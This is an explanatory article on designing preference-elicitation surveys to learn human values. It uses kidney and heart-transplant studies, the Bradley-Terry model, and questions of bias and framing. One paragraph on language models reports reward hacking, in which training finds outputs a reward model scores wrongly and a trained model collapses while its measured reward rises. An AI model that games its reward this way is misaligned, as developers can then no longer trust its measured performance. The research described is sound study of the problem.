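# Designing preference-elicitation scenarios for learning human values from survey responses

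## How survey answers become a model of values

Preference elicitation is the practice of learning what people care about by asking them to choose between options and fitting a statistical model to their choices. Marketers and economists have long used it to predict what people will buy. AI researchers use it to give a system a numerical stand-in for human judgement, which the system can then use to decide cases no person has looked at, such as which patient should get an organ first, which path a robot should take, or which of two draft replies a chatbot should send. The quality of the stand-in depends on who answers and what they are asked, but researchers can design only the questions.

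### One kidney and two patients

Suppose one donor kidney is available and two patients could use it. A respondent sees the following and has to pick.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life expected from the transplant | 20 | 10 |
| Years on the waiting list | 3 | 7 |

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants 60 questions of this kind per session, with four or five facts about each patient. Two facts are enough here and keep the arithmetic short.

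A *scenario* is the situation that the respondent judges. A *feature* (health economists say "attribute") is a property that can differ between the patients, such as years on the waiting list, and a *level* is a value that the feature can take in the survey. Boerstler and colleagues used four levels for waiting time (1, 3, 5 and 7 years) and five for life-years gained (from 0 to 25). The question is a *pairwise comparison* because the respondent must choose one of two options.

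What the researcher wants from the answers is a *weight* for each feature, a number for how much that feature counts in the respondent's choices. Imagine someone for whom each life-year gained adds 0.2 to a patient's score and each year waited adds 0.3. Patient A then scores 4.0 + 0.9 = 4.9, and patient B scores 2.0 + 2.1 = 4.1. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, turns such scores into the chance of a choice:

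$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \sum_j w_j\,(x_{Aj}-x_{Bj})$$

Here $x_{Aj}$ is patient A's level on feature $j$, $w_j$ is the weight of that feature, and $d$ is the difference between the two patients' scores. Patient A gains 10 more life-years than patient B, which adds 2.0 to $d$. Patient B has waited 4 years longer, which subtracts 1.2. So $d$ is 0.8, and the respondent chooses A about 69% of the time.

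The formula uses only the differences between the two patients. If both had waited seven years, waiting time would drop out of the sum and the answer would provide no information about its weight. The model also never treats a choice as certain. It gives the higher-scoring patient a 95% chance of being chosen when the scores differ by 3, and each patient a 50% chance when the scores are equal. This suits human answers because people misread things, waver, and think of considerations the survey left out. When Boerstler and colleagues repeated controversial scenarios, participants changed their answers roughly 10 to 18% of the time.

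### From answers to weights

One scenario cannot settle two weights. Suppose, unrealistically, that the respondent answered the kidney question hundreds of times and picked A in 69% of them. The learner could conclude that 10 life-years minus 4 years of waiting comes to 0.8. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 satisfy that, but so do 0.08 and 0, or 0.4 and 0.8. A second scenario with different gaps is what narrows it down. Let A gain only 5 more life-years and let B have waited 6 years longer. The same respondent now has a score difference of 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8 and picks A about 31% of the time. Writing $w_L$ for the weight of a life-year and $w_W$ for the weight of a year waited, the learner has

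$$10w_L - 4w_W = 0.8, \qquad 5w_L - 6w_W = -0.8,$$

and the only solution is 0.2 and 0.3.

Real surveys rarely repeat a scenario often enough to estimate percentages like these directly. Respondents usually answer many different scenarios once each, and the learner searches for the weights that make all the answers most probable. Under weights of 0.2 and 0.3, an answer of "A" to the first scenario has probability 0.69 and "B" has probability 0.31. The learner multiplies the probabilities of the answers respondents gave and keeps the weights with the highest product. This method is logistic regression on feature differences. The result is a *value model*, which takes in two options and predicts the respondent's choice. Developers call it a *reward model* when they use it to train or steer an AI system.

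*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives a small invented example of how the fit behaves. For each pair among three patients, 100 people choose one. They pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. Each patient gets one score, and the chance of picking a over b is a's score divided by the sum of a's and b's scores. This is the same model as above, with the scores exponentiated. The best-fitting scores for a, b and c are in the ratio 1.00 to 0.57 to 0.40, which implies 64, 71 and 59 choices. These differ slightly from the actual counts because only the ratios between scores matter, so the model has two free numbers to fit three percentages.

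In their actual survey, 289 people each judged all 28 possible pairs of eight patient profiles, giving 8,092 answers in total. With so few profiles, a researcher can give each its own score and ignore the features. This quickly becomes impossible as the number of profiles grows. The second of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies had 5.76 million possible comparisons, and no participant answered more than 600. Putting weights on features lets a model predict answers to the comparisons a participant never judged.

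The ratio of the weights shows how the person trades one feature against the other. Here it is 0.3 to 0.2, so a year of waiting counts as much as one and a half life-years. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the person chooses. Someone with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 makes the same trade-off but picks patient A 83% of the time instead of 69%. A large weight by itself can therefore mean that the feature matters a lot to the respondent, or just that the respondent answers with little random error.

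The weighted sum also assumes that the step from 0 to 10 life-years counts exactly as much as the step from 10 to 20, and many people probably don't think that way. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), which uses Boerstler and colleagues' kidney data, describes, among others, a decision-maker who values each extra life-year less than the one before. But simple weights did well in at least one direct comparison. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of different heart allocation systems and let them explain their choices in writing. Language models given both the earlier answers and the explanations correctly predicted at most 79.2% of new answers, while the weighted sum predicted 82.3%.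 However, 13 people answered 10 new questions each, so the gap is only four answers out of 130. This supports the claim that the weighted sum is no worse than the language models more than the claim that it is better.

### Three meanings of accuracy

Researchers may mean different things when they call a value model accurate, and much of the apparent disagreement about survey design comes from this.

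*Weight recovery* is how close the fitted weights come to the true ones. Researchers can check this only in a simulation, where they invent the respondent and so know the true weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) measures it by the angle between the two lists of weights, with a score of 1 when the proportions match.

Researchers can't look up a real person's true weights, so they usually measure *held-out accuracy* instead. They leave some answers out of the fitting and count how many of them the model predicts correctly. Zilberstein and colleagues asked each of 26 people about 40 questions, then 10 more as a test, and their models predicted 75.8% of the test answers correctly.

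A fitted model can also be judged by the decisions it leads to, that is, by whether the respondent would like the route, organ policy or chatbot produced by optimising the fitted score. Wilde and colleagues measure this as the share of the best attainable reward that the result achieves, calculated with the respondent's true weights.

A model can predict well with badly wrong weights. If the patient who gains more life-years in the kidney survey had always waited less, by 4 years for every 10 extra life-years, then weights of 0.08 on life-years and 0 on waiting time would predict every answer as well as the true weights do. This includes the held-out answers, because they come from the same survey. But if a hospital then applied the model to two patients with equal expected gains, one of whom had waited 4 years longer, the model would give each patient a 50% chance of being chosen, while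 the respondent would favour the one who had waited longer 77% of the time.

In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) proved results for a learner that receives pairs from a fixed source and for one that chooses the pairs itself. If respondents make no errors, the number of answers the first learner needs to predict further answers from the same source grows only in proportion to the number of features. But for a large class of sources, no reasonable number of answers is enough to recover the weights, even without errors. Random error makes learning harder and, in the worst case, prevents accurate prediction too. A learner that chooses the pairs can recover the weights with or without random error. An earlier result that Ge and colleagues cite shows that a learner that cannot choose the pairs can also recover the weights, provided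 that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs vary enough in every direction. A survey designer can therefore do much to make the weights recoverable by choosing which levels appear together.

Conversely, mediocre weights can still produce excellent decisions. Wilde and colleagues simulated drivers with preferences over ten features and compared two ways of choosing questions. The first picks the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. The second shows two routes for which mistaking one set of preferences for the other would lose the most reward. After 20 questions, the first method had clearly better weight recovery (0.77 against 0.67), but both reached 97% of the best attainable reward. Many different weights lead a route planner to the same route, and errors in the weights reduce the reward only when they change the route.

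Freedman and colleagues found something similar. Their fitted scores gave the top patient profile more than four times the weight of the runner-up. When they replaced these scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order and reran their simulated kidney exchange, they got almost the same matches. The setting partly explains this, because the scores only broke ties between solutions that already gave the maximum number of transplants. The sizes of the scores would matter if a system had to trade one large benefit against several small ones. But if a decision depends only on the ranking, a survey can aim to learn just that. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes a way to choose questions that does this, without trying to distinguish between sets of weights that rank the options the same way.

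A more worrying problem, seen in language models, is that a model of values can have good held-out accuracy and still lead to bad decisions. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar scores on standard tests of pairwise judgement, each used to train the same smaller language model. Measured reward rose steadily in both runs, but one of the trained models kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a milder version. Scores on a popular reward-model test track quality overall, but a higher score does not reliably give a better trained model, and training with the smallest reward model tended to produce longer answers. Training searches for outputs that the reward model scores highly. A hard enough search will find outputs that it scores wrongly, even if such errors are rare in the test set, and engineers call this reward hacking.

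Measuring decision quality requires choosing whose weights to judge it by. Zilberstein and colleagues used their fitted weights to design a heart allocation policy and found that it reached 95% of what a planner with perfect foresight could achieve, against 66% for the current US policy. But they computed both percentages with the weights from the survey, so an error in those weights would not show up in either. A policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted life-years to gain, ignoring the other five objectives, already reached 92%. The pattern of the model's errors is more reassuring. Most were close calls, where a wrong choice matters least, and accuracy rises from 75.8% to 91.2% if we excuse errors where the model favoured the wrong option by no more than 0.1 on its own scale.

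### From marketing to AI

The method is much older than its use in AI. The psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled food preferences from comparisons in the 1920s. In the 1970s market researchers, notably Paul Green of the Wharton School, developed *conjoint analysis*. They made cards that each described a product by four or five features, asked people to rank or rate the cards, and inferred from the answers how much people valued each level of each feature. The name reflects the idea that people judge the features jointly, as they would in a shop.

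The method appealed to researchers because they could invent the cars and vary each property separately. In a car dealer's sales records, the expensive cars may also be the fast ones and the German ones, and then no amount of data will show which property buyers are paying for. The lopsided kidney survey has the same problem. Jordan Louviere and others later replaced ratings with choices, arguing that buyers choose products rather than rate them. The economist Daniel McFadden developed the theory of choice with random error, which includes the Bradley-Terry model. Health economists adopted the choice version and called it a "discrete choice experiment".

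Marketers want to predict what respondents will choose, whereas AI developers want a machine to act on what respondents said. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research programme in which a system learns a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimises it. Around the same time, researchers were collecting choices about whom a self-driving car should spare (the Moral Machine) and which patient should get a kidney. With chatbots, the options are whole pieces of text, usually without a list of features. A neural network scores each option, replacing the weighted sum, but developers commonly fit the network with the same Bradley-Terry formula.

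### A preference is not a value

All of these methods work on preferences, which *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from values. The paper presents a questionnaire that measures whether users feel that an AI system shares their values. It defines a value as a guiding principle that holds across situations, such as fairness, and a preference as a ranking of particular options, given what the person values and is trying to do. It classes the comparisons used to train reward models as preferences.

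Most of the field does not distinguish preferences from values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review cited by Hegemann and colleagues, found that 82% of 94 papers on value alignment treat preferences as a stand-in for values. Only 9% start from principles, and 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. The 82% figure is probably too high for alignment research as a whole, because Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers citing four well-known works, three of which have learning from human feedback or preferences in the title. But it is hard to dispute as a description of the research that uses surveys and comparisons to train AI systems.

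*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises two objections to substituting preferences for values that apply directly to the kidney example. First, preferences lose the content of values. A respondent may favour the patient who has waited longer because queues are fair, or because long waits suggest worse health, but the model gives waiting time the same weight of 0.3 in both cases. Second, some values may have no common measure, in which case the model imposes a rate of "one and a half life-years per year waited" that the respondent doesn't believe in. A comparison survey with only two answers cannot record this.

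Despite these problems, preferences are still useful evidence about values, as Hegemann and colleagues say, but the problems do affect how well a fitted model generalizes. In their example, an assistant answers a teacher's mail. The teacher values consistency and has always refused thesis extensions, so when a student asks for one after a family emergency, the assistant politely refuses. The teacher would have said yes. The assistant knew all of the teacher's past choices, but none of them involved an emergency like this one.

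## Choosing the features and the kind of thing compared

The kidney example gave each patient two features because two were enough for the arithmetic. In a real survey, researchers have to choose which features to put in the table, and they can't estimate a weight in the value model for a feature that no respondent saw. They also have to decide what each column describes, such as one patient or the results that a whole allocation system produces in a year.

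### From a long list to a short one

Health economists have the most settled routine for finding features. They start with a long list drawn from published research, experts such as clinicians, and interviews or focus groups with the people whose preferences they want to learn. Then they shorten it, often by asking people to rank or vote on the candidates. Some also have a few people talk through a draft of the survey to check whether they understand the features as intended. Others run a small pilot first.

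Each source covers gaps in the others. Published research contains only what earlier researchers thought of, experts may not notice what bothers a patient, and patients may raise things that no decision-maker can change.

Nearly all published studies of patients' preferences that describe how they developed their features used interviews or focus groups with patients. About three quarters reviewed the literature, and the same share consulted experts. But only about half explain how the interviews affected which features they kept, and about one in seven explain this for the literature review. Studies that used a ranking exercise explain its effect much more often, probably because a ranking is easy to report. All these figures come from the better-documented studies, and many other papers hardly describe feature selection at all. A reader therefore often can't tell whether a feature is missing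 because respondents didn't care about it, because it was hard to put into words, or because nobody thought of it.

### Guessing what the survey leaves out

Respondents may still imagine a feature that the table leaves out. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) quotes a participant whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney patients. One patient would live 10 more years and had one dependent, while the other would live 20 more years and had none. The participant supposed that the dependent might be a child, and reasoned that ten years would be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". In a model fitted to such answers, the weight on "one dependent" partly reflects the young child whom the participant imagined.

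Political scientists have the same problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that respondents who read that a hypothetical country is a democracy also change their beliefs about where it is. If they then want to treat the country differently, the reason may be its location rather than its government. Such surveys need what Dafoe and colleagues call *information equivalence*, meaning that changing one feature must not change respondents' beliefs about any of the others.

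A short derivation shows how much damage a guess does. Write $x$ for a feature that the survey shows, $z$ for one that it omits, and $w_x$ and $w_z$ for their true weights. Suppose the respondent guesses the missing feature from the visible one, and expects $z$ to rise by $b$ for every unit of $x$. The guessed difference between the patients is then $z_A - z_B = b(x_A - x_B)$, and the score difference becomes

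$$d = w_x(x_A-x_B) + w_z\,b\,(x_A-x_B) = (w_x + b\,w_z)(x_A-x_B).$$

The learner's data include only $x$, so it fits a weight of $w_x + b\,w_z$. Statisticians call the extra term, $b\,w_z$, omitted-variable bias. If the survey shows several features, the same formula holds for each, where $b$ is the change in the guess of $z$ when that feature rises by one unit and the other visible features stay fixed.

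The respondent from the kidney example has true weights of 0.2 per life-year and 0.3 per year waited. Suppose the survey leaves out life-years, and this respondent thinks that people who have waited longer are sicker and will gain half a life-year less for each year waited. Then $b$ is −0.5, and the fitted weight on waiting is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, a third less than the true weight. If the respondent instead expected them to gain one and a half life-years less for each year waited, the fitted weight would be zero, and the researcher would conclude that this person doesn't care about waiting.

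Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the error, because the respondent makes the same guess in the held-out questions. The error can also stay hidden in use, as long as waiting and life-years are related in the way the respondent believes. It causes problems when a hospital knows each patient's life-years and counts them separately. For example, if patient B has waited four years longer than patient A but would gain two fewer life-years, the respondent would put B ahead by 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. A system that combines the fitted waiting weight of 0.2 with a life-year weight of 0.2 from another survey would put B ahead by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, because it subtracts the lost life-years twice, once through the waiting weight and once directly.

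Varying the levels at random does not prevent this, because randomisation breaks links between features in the table but not the link in the respondent's beliefs. Stating the missing feature helps, because the respondent no longer has to guess it. It also improves guesses about things closely related to that feature, but not about everything else. When respondents' guesses are unrelated to what is on the screen, $b$ is zero and the harm is milder. Their varying guesses then act like random error, which shrinks all the weights and leaves the ratios between them roughly unchanged.

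Ranking features by importance is not enough to decide which ones to drop from the list, because the bias from dropping a feature is the product of $b$ and $w_z$. Dropping a moderately important feature that people readily infer from something else in the table can distort the remaining weights more than dropping a very important one that they would never infer from the table.

### Keeping background assumptions equal

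No table can state everything, so some researchers try to even out respondents' guesses about what is left out. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and picked the one they preferred. The proposals had three features with two levels each. The aim was either people's safety or technological innovation, either government authorities or technology firms wrote the rules, and the rules applied either nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

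"Innovation" is vaguer than "safety", and respondents might picture a specific harm on one side and nothing specific on the other. So each group of three pairs opened with a short text that described concrete benefits and risks of AI in that area, at similar length. The labels for the levels had parallel, neutral wording. The general questions about AI that respondents answered beforehand used scales with balanced ends, to avoid pushing anyone in one direction. Aiming at safety rather than innovation made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to win, roughly four times the effect of either other feature.

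Everyone read the introductory texts, so there is no comparison group for measuring their effect. There is slight evidence, though, that earlier reading affected later answers. The preference for government over firms was 3 to 4 points stronger in the areas that respondents reached second or third than in the first, a shift about as large as the feature's average effect. The preference for safety hardly changed. Reading more about AI's risks may have strengthened the preference for government, but practice or tiredness could have done so too.

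The texts also reduced guessing only about AI, because they did not describe the proposals. Using three features for each proposal kept the comparison easy to read but left respondents a lot to fill in. A respondent who reads that technology firms will write the rules may expect weak rules, while another who has a low opinion of the local authorities may expect the firms to do a better job. Lundgren and Tallberg found more openness to private regulation in Brazil and South Africa, and they connect this with earlier research in which people turned to non-state bodies where the state was poorly equipped to govern. If that is the explanation, these respondents were judging competence, which was not in the table, and the weight on "government" includes that judgment.

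### Asking about patients or about policies

Most surveys of this kind use *case questions*, such as which of two patients should get a kidney or which of two replies a chatbot should send. In an *outcome question*, respondents choose the better of two whole systems, each described by its results.

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that organ surveys should use outcome questions, because case questions confuse means with ends. Who gets a particular heart is a means to ends such as long lives, few deaths on the waiting list and fair access. To answer a case question well, a respondent has to work out which choice, repeated thousands of times, would achieve those ends, and the answer is often not obvious. For example, giving each heart to the sickest patient may not save the most life, because a very sick patient may live only a short time after the operation.

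Questions about a scoring formula are even further from the ends people care about. The US transplant system now ranks patients waiting for lungs by adding up points for their attributes, and it may soon do the same for hearts. Members of the public can help set the points through an exercise that asks which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, matters more if all else is equal. People can probably choose between these only by guessing how each one affects patients.

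Asking about outcomes also gives a designer more useful answers. Weights on outcomes define a goal, and a computer can search for the rule for allocating hearts that best reaches it. Weights on patients' attributes instead define the rule itself, which is what the designer wants to improve. Some earlier researchers had also asked about the results of policies, including in a survey on care during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they did so to pick a policy from a fixed list. With outcome weights, a designer can score any policy whose results can be predicted, including one that nobody has thought of yet.

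### The heart-transplant study

Zilberstein and colleagues took their six features from earlier research on heart allocation and refined them with clinical experts. The table shows each feature's range, the average weight given to a change across that full range, and the results of three policies in a simulation.

| Feature | Range | Average weight | Current US policy | Most life-years first | Policy optimised for the weights |
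|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 5–22 | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival of listed patients without a transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
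| Average miles a heart travels | 0–1,000 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |

Respondents saw the results for two hypothetical systems in separate columns, with the differences in a third. The numbers were in their natural units, with yearly totals alongside rates and averages. In one example, 67.4% of untransplanted patients survived for a year under system B and 53.5% under system A, and the third column showed this as 692 fewer deaths a year under B. Respondents could choose A, B or "too close to call", and explain their choice in writing. They all saw the same layout, so we can't tell from the study whether the column of differences helped.

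An algorithm chose each question based on the previous answers. If someone prefers A to B, the learner can discard every set of weights that scores B higher. For up to 30 questions, the algorithm picked pairs that would cut the remaining space of possible weights near its middle. This method is fast at first but can stall once little space is left, and nobody can predict how many questions it will need.

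If the weights were still too uncertain after that, the procedure switched to a slower method with a guaranteed limit. This method keeps a list of millions of candidate outcome profiles, uses pairwise questions to rank a small sample of them, and removes every profile that cannot be the respondent's favourite given that ranking. Zilberstein and colleagues scale the profiles so that the levels in a person's favourite are in the same proportions as that person's weights, which means that finding the favourite reveals the weights.

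They chose this combination after simulating respondents with 20 random sets of weights. Questions chosen at random had not determined the weights after 250 attempts. The cutting method alone took up to about 50 questions and the slower method alone could take more than 100, while the combination needed fewer than either. An algorithm by Ge and colleagues needed about as few questions as the combination. But when the simulated respondents made mistakes on close pairs, the combination had 30% less error in the weights than that algorithm, which was a main reason for choosing it for a survey of real people.

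The 26 people who finished the survey each answered between 17 and 74 questions. Another 22 quit, after about eight questions on average, and the analysis excludes them. The invitations went to academic communities. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates, and 15 lived in the north-east of the United States. Because the sample was small and highly educated, and nearly half of those who started dropped out, the weights are weak evidence of what the American public wants.

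The weights predicted 75.8% of held-out answers correctly, or 80.0% excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call", which count as errors unless the two scores are exactly equal. Both figures are well below what the algorithm is designed to achieve. It stops when the weights should be within 0.05 of the true ones, and weights that close would predict nearly every answer from a respondent who made no errors and used a weighted sum. Real respondents must therefore make errors, use something other than a weighted sum, or both, and the study's results don't show which.

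The comparison with language models is mildly reassuring about the choice of features. Respondents who cared about something outside the table could have written it down for a language model to use, yet no model beat the weighted sum, not even the best one, which was given the fitted weights as a hint. Without that hint, the three models that Zilberstein and colleagues tried predicted 64.6% to 73.1% of the new answers. Using the weights for clear cases and a language model for close ones gave 74.6% to 77.7%. But the comparison included anyone who had explained even a single answer, so the models had little text to use for some respondents.

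Because each weight refers to a feature's full range, the weights translate into trade-offs. Going from 5 to 22 life-years per heart adds 0.37 to a system's score, and going from 50% to 100% survival on the waiting list adds 0.28. So one more life-year per heart was worth about as much as four more percentage points of waiting-list survival. Respondents disagreed a good deal, and Zilberstein and colleagues averaged their weights.

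They then trained a neural network to imitate the allocations that, in hindsight, would have scored highest in early 2019, and tested this optimised policy in a simulation with real records from the rest of that year. The current policy scored 0.308, a policy of putting most life-years first scored 0.430, the optimised policy scored 0.441 and perfect foresight scored 0.466. The optimised policy therefore closes 84% of the gap between the current policy and perfect foresight, and putting life-years first closes 77%. The headline figures, which put the optimised policy at 95% of the perfect-foresight score and the current policy at 66%, depend on the scale's arbitrary zero point.

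About nine tenths of the optimised policy's improvement over the current one comes from life-years alone. The other five weights made a smaller but not trivial difference. Compared with putting life-years first, the optimised policy raised the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities from 60.8% to 66.2%, but gained about a tenth of a life-year less per heart.

These results don't test the argument about means and ends. Respondents answered questions only about outcomes, not about individual patients, so the study can't show that questions about individual patients would have led to a worse policy. Even if a survey about individual patients had revealed only that life-years matter most, the resulting policy would have achieved most of the gain. A proper test would involve asking the same people both kinds of question, building a policy from each set of answers, and letting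 them choose between the two policies.

Outcome questions don't eliminate guessing either. The miles a heart travels matter only because a heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, so a long journey raises the risk of losing it. Whether respondents give miles any weight may depend on whether they know this.

### Priorities that concern the whole rule

A stronger reason to look beyond single cases is that some of what people want from a decision system concerns the system as a whole. For example, a person may want a minority group to receive its fair share of kidneys. Whether the next kidney should go to a member of that group then depends on who got the others.

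Flanigan and Si analyze how such a person answers case questions. In their model, a *rule* fixes the decision in every possible case, and a person has several *priorities*, each a ranking of whole rules. A priority is *separable* if the decision it favors in one case doesn't depend on the rule's decisions in the others. Saving as many people as possible is separable, but giving groups their fair shares, looking after the worst-off and treating like cases alike are not. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley-Terry model and related models correspond exactly to people whose priorities are all separable and who can always decide.

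Their smallest example has two people, here called Ann and Bob, and two goods to hand out. There are four rules: both goods to Ann, both to Bob, or one each in either order. Someone who cares about the worst-off values the two rules that share the goods at 1 and the other two at 0. This person is then asked who should get the first good, without being told who gets the second. The first good should go to whoever isn't getting the second, and the gain is 1 either way. If the person gives both possibilities equal weight, the gains cancel out and leave no reason to favour Ann or Bob.

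Suppose this person also has some family loyalty, and puts a weight of 0.9 on the worst-off and 0.1 on favouring Ann, a relative. The concern for the worst-off cancels out of every answer, leaving only the loyalty, so the learned rule gives Ann everything. By the person's own priorities, that rule scores 0.10, while sharing scores 0.95. More data or a better fitting method would not help, because someone who cared only about family would give the same answers, apart from a difference in random error.

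Exact cancellation depends on the symmetry of the example. Other priorities of this kind do affect the answers, but a learner that assumes separability misinterprets the effect. For example, someone might want Ann to get 55% of the goods and Bob 45%, and mind each person's miss in proportion to its square. With two goods, the best option is one each. If Bob is getting the other good, giving this one to Ann improves the outcome by 0.6. If Ann is getting the other good, giving this one to Bob improves it by only 0.4. On average, then, giving this good to Ann looks slightly better. The same is true of the other good, so the learner recommends giving both to Ann, which misses the target by far more than giving them one each.

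These are proofs about an idealised respondent, and Flanigan and Si did not test them on people. The cancellation requires respondents to treat all the ways the rest of the system might behave alike, which real people probably don't do. Many have some idea of how the system works today, and a respondent who believes that a group is losing out may favour its members in one case after another. The answers then do reflect the wish for fair shares, but mixed with a belief about the present system, just as the weight on waiting time absorbed a belief about life-years. A system that used the weight learned from these answers would keep favouring the group after the imbalance had gone.

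Flanigan and Si suggest asking people in words how the rule should behave, turning each priority into a formula, and using those formulas to interpret the case answers. This could correct the misreading in the 55% example, but it could not recover a priority that cancels out completely. Researchers need another kind of question for that.

Outcome questions are one candidate, since they show respondents the overall pattern. The heart survey did this for fairness by including the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups. But its weighted sum always counts a higher rate as better, while someone who wants fair shares wants each group to do only as well as other patients. The table would have to include the gap between each group's rate and that of other patients to capture this preference. A table of results also can't show whether a rule treats individual patients equally. Equal treatment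 requires the same decision for two patients who differ only in, say, ethnicity, and a system can violate this requirement in many cases while giving both groups identical transplant rates.

### What case questions do well

Case questions have the advantage of being concrete. Most people can picture two patients, and doctors have to choose between real ones. The participant who thought about a child losing a parent was responding to a particular person's situation, and a row of transplant rates would probably not have prompted that thought. Perhaps so many people abandoned the heart survey because six rows of statistics about a national system are hard to care about or judge, but without a comparison group this is only a guess.

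The argument about means and ends also holds only if people care about nothing but ends, and some don't. A person may think that whoever has waited longest has a claim to the next kidney, even if honouring such claims means fewer life-years overall. That is a view about how to decide, so the person can't express it in answer to a question that shows only results.

Case weights are also easier to use, because a hospital can apply them directly to the patients on its list. Outcome weights need a model that predicts each policy's outcomes. The heart study, for example, estimated life-years with statistical models of past patients. If those estimates are wrong, the computer will choose the wrong policy, even if the survey measured people's preferences well.

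For separable priorities, Flanigan and Si's equivalence favours case questions too. If someone wants the system to produce as many life-years as possible, the value of the whole is the sum over the cases, so enough answers about single cases can reveal everything the designer needs. Case questions leave gaps when priorities are not separable, and this is true outside medicine as well. Developers train chatbots largely on case questions, and a person who compares two replies can see that one is unfair to a politician, but can't tell from that pair whether the chatbot is a little harsher on one party than on the other across a million conversations.

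## Explaining the features to lay respondents

A respondent who misreads a feature still picks an option, and the learner still fits a weight to that answer. Quaife and Chiandet (2025), in *You've Been Framed*, nearly ran into this problem in a survey about contraceptives. One feature was how often a woman takes the product, and one of its levels was "three-monthly". They tested a draft on 11 people, some of whom thought aloud by phone, and found that readers took the label to mean three times a month. They changed it to "one every 3 months". Otherwise, the fitted weights could have ranked a dose every three months below a monthly one, even among women who wanted as few doses as possible.

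A misreading that many respondents share distorts a particular weight. Confusion that varies from person to person mostly lowers *choice consistency*, which is how closely someone's answers follow a single set of weights.

### Rewriting one technical feature

Suppose a kidney survey includes the chance of organ rejection. The table shows how a designer might rewrite a clinician's note about patient B for lay respondents. The figures are invented.

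| Change | Text about patient B |
|---|---|
| Clinician's draft | Allograft rejection: p = 0.12 |
| Use a plain label | Chance that the body attacks the new kidney: 0.12 |
| Add the period and the group | Chance that the body attacks the new kidney within a year, for patients like this one: 0.12 |
| Put a count of people beside the percentage | Out of 100 patients like this one, the body attacks the new kidney within a year in 12 (12%) |
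| Give both sides of the risk | Out of 100 patients like this one, the body attacks the new kidney within a year in 12 (12%) and does not in 88 (88%) |

If patient A's risk is 8% and patient B's is 12%, the text should give both out of 100, as "8 in 100" and "12 in 100". Some readers will get "1 in 12" and "1 in 8" backwards, although both are about right, because the larger risk has the smaller number. Relative figures such as "50% more likely" tend to make a risk seem bigger than it is, and this one would be equally correct for a rise from 2 to 3 in 1,000.

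The respondent also needs to know what rejection leads to. A short definition could explain that doctors can often stop it with medicine, but that some patients lose the kidney and return to dialysis. Because this is too long to repeat in every question, many surveys put such definitions behind a link. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, for instance, participants could open an explanation of any feature while making a choice.

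Defining rejection can cause the double counting described in the previous section. If the table also lists life-years, and those estimates already account for rejection, a respondent who reads about lost kidneys may subtract the same harm again. Adding a sentence to the definition that says the life-years already include this risk should prevent this.

The last row of the table is there because people respond differently to a risk depending on whether they see the chance that it happens or the chance that it doesn't. Quaife and Chiandet showed 411 women the share of users who would not become pregnant in a year (95%, for example) and 341 women the share who would (5%). Which wording a woman saw depended on whether her age was even or odd. The weight on effectiveness differed by 18% between the groups, and was larger among women who saw the share who would become pregnant. According to the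 fitted weights, the average woman in that group would give up about 3.2 percentage points of effectiveness for a method without hormones, compared with about 3.9 in the other group. When Quaife and Chiandet asked the women to rank the features, the two groups' rankings did not differ significantly, so a ranking question would not have revealed the effect.

The period a designer chooses also influences the weight respondents give to effectiveness. Some questions gave effectiveness over three years, calculated from the one-year figures (95% in one year becomes 0.95³, or 86%, in three). Each percentage point then counted for about 10% less. This may be reasonable, because British health guidelines discount later benefits by 3.5% a year, which comes to nearly the same reduction over three years.

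### When words and pictures give different weights

Knowing which format respondents understand better or prefer isn't enough to know whether the format changes the weights. In *Words or graphics to present a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues, 2015), the parents of 959 newborns answered the same nine questions about a rotavirus vaccine twice, once with the levels in words and once in graphics. The graphics did not improve understanding, and parents preferred the words. The two formats also produced different weights, and therefore different predictions of how many parents would have their baby vaccinated. Parents who began with the words gave the most consistent answers.

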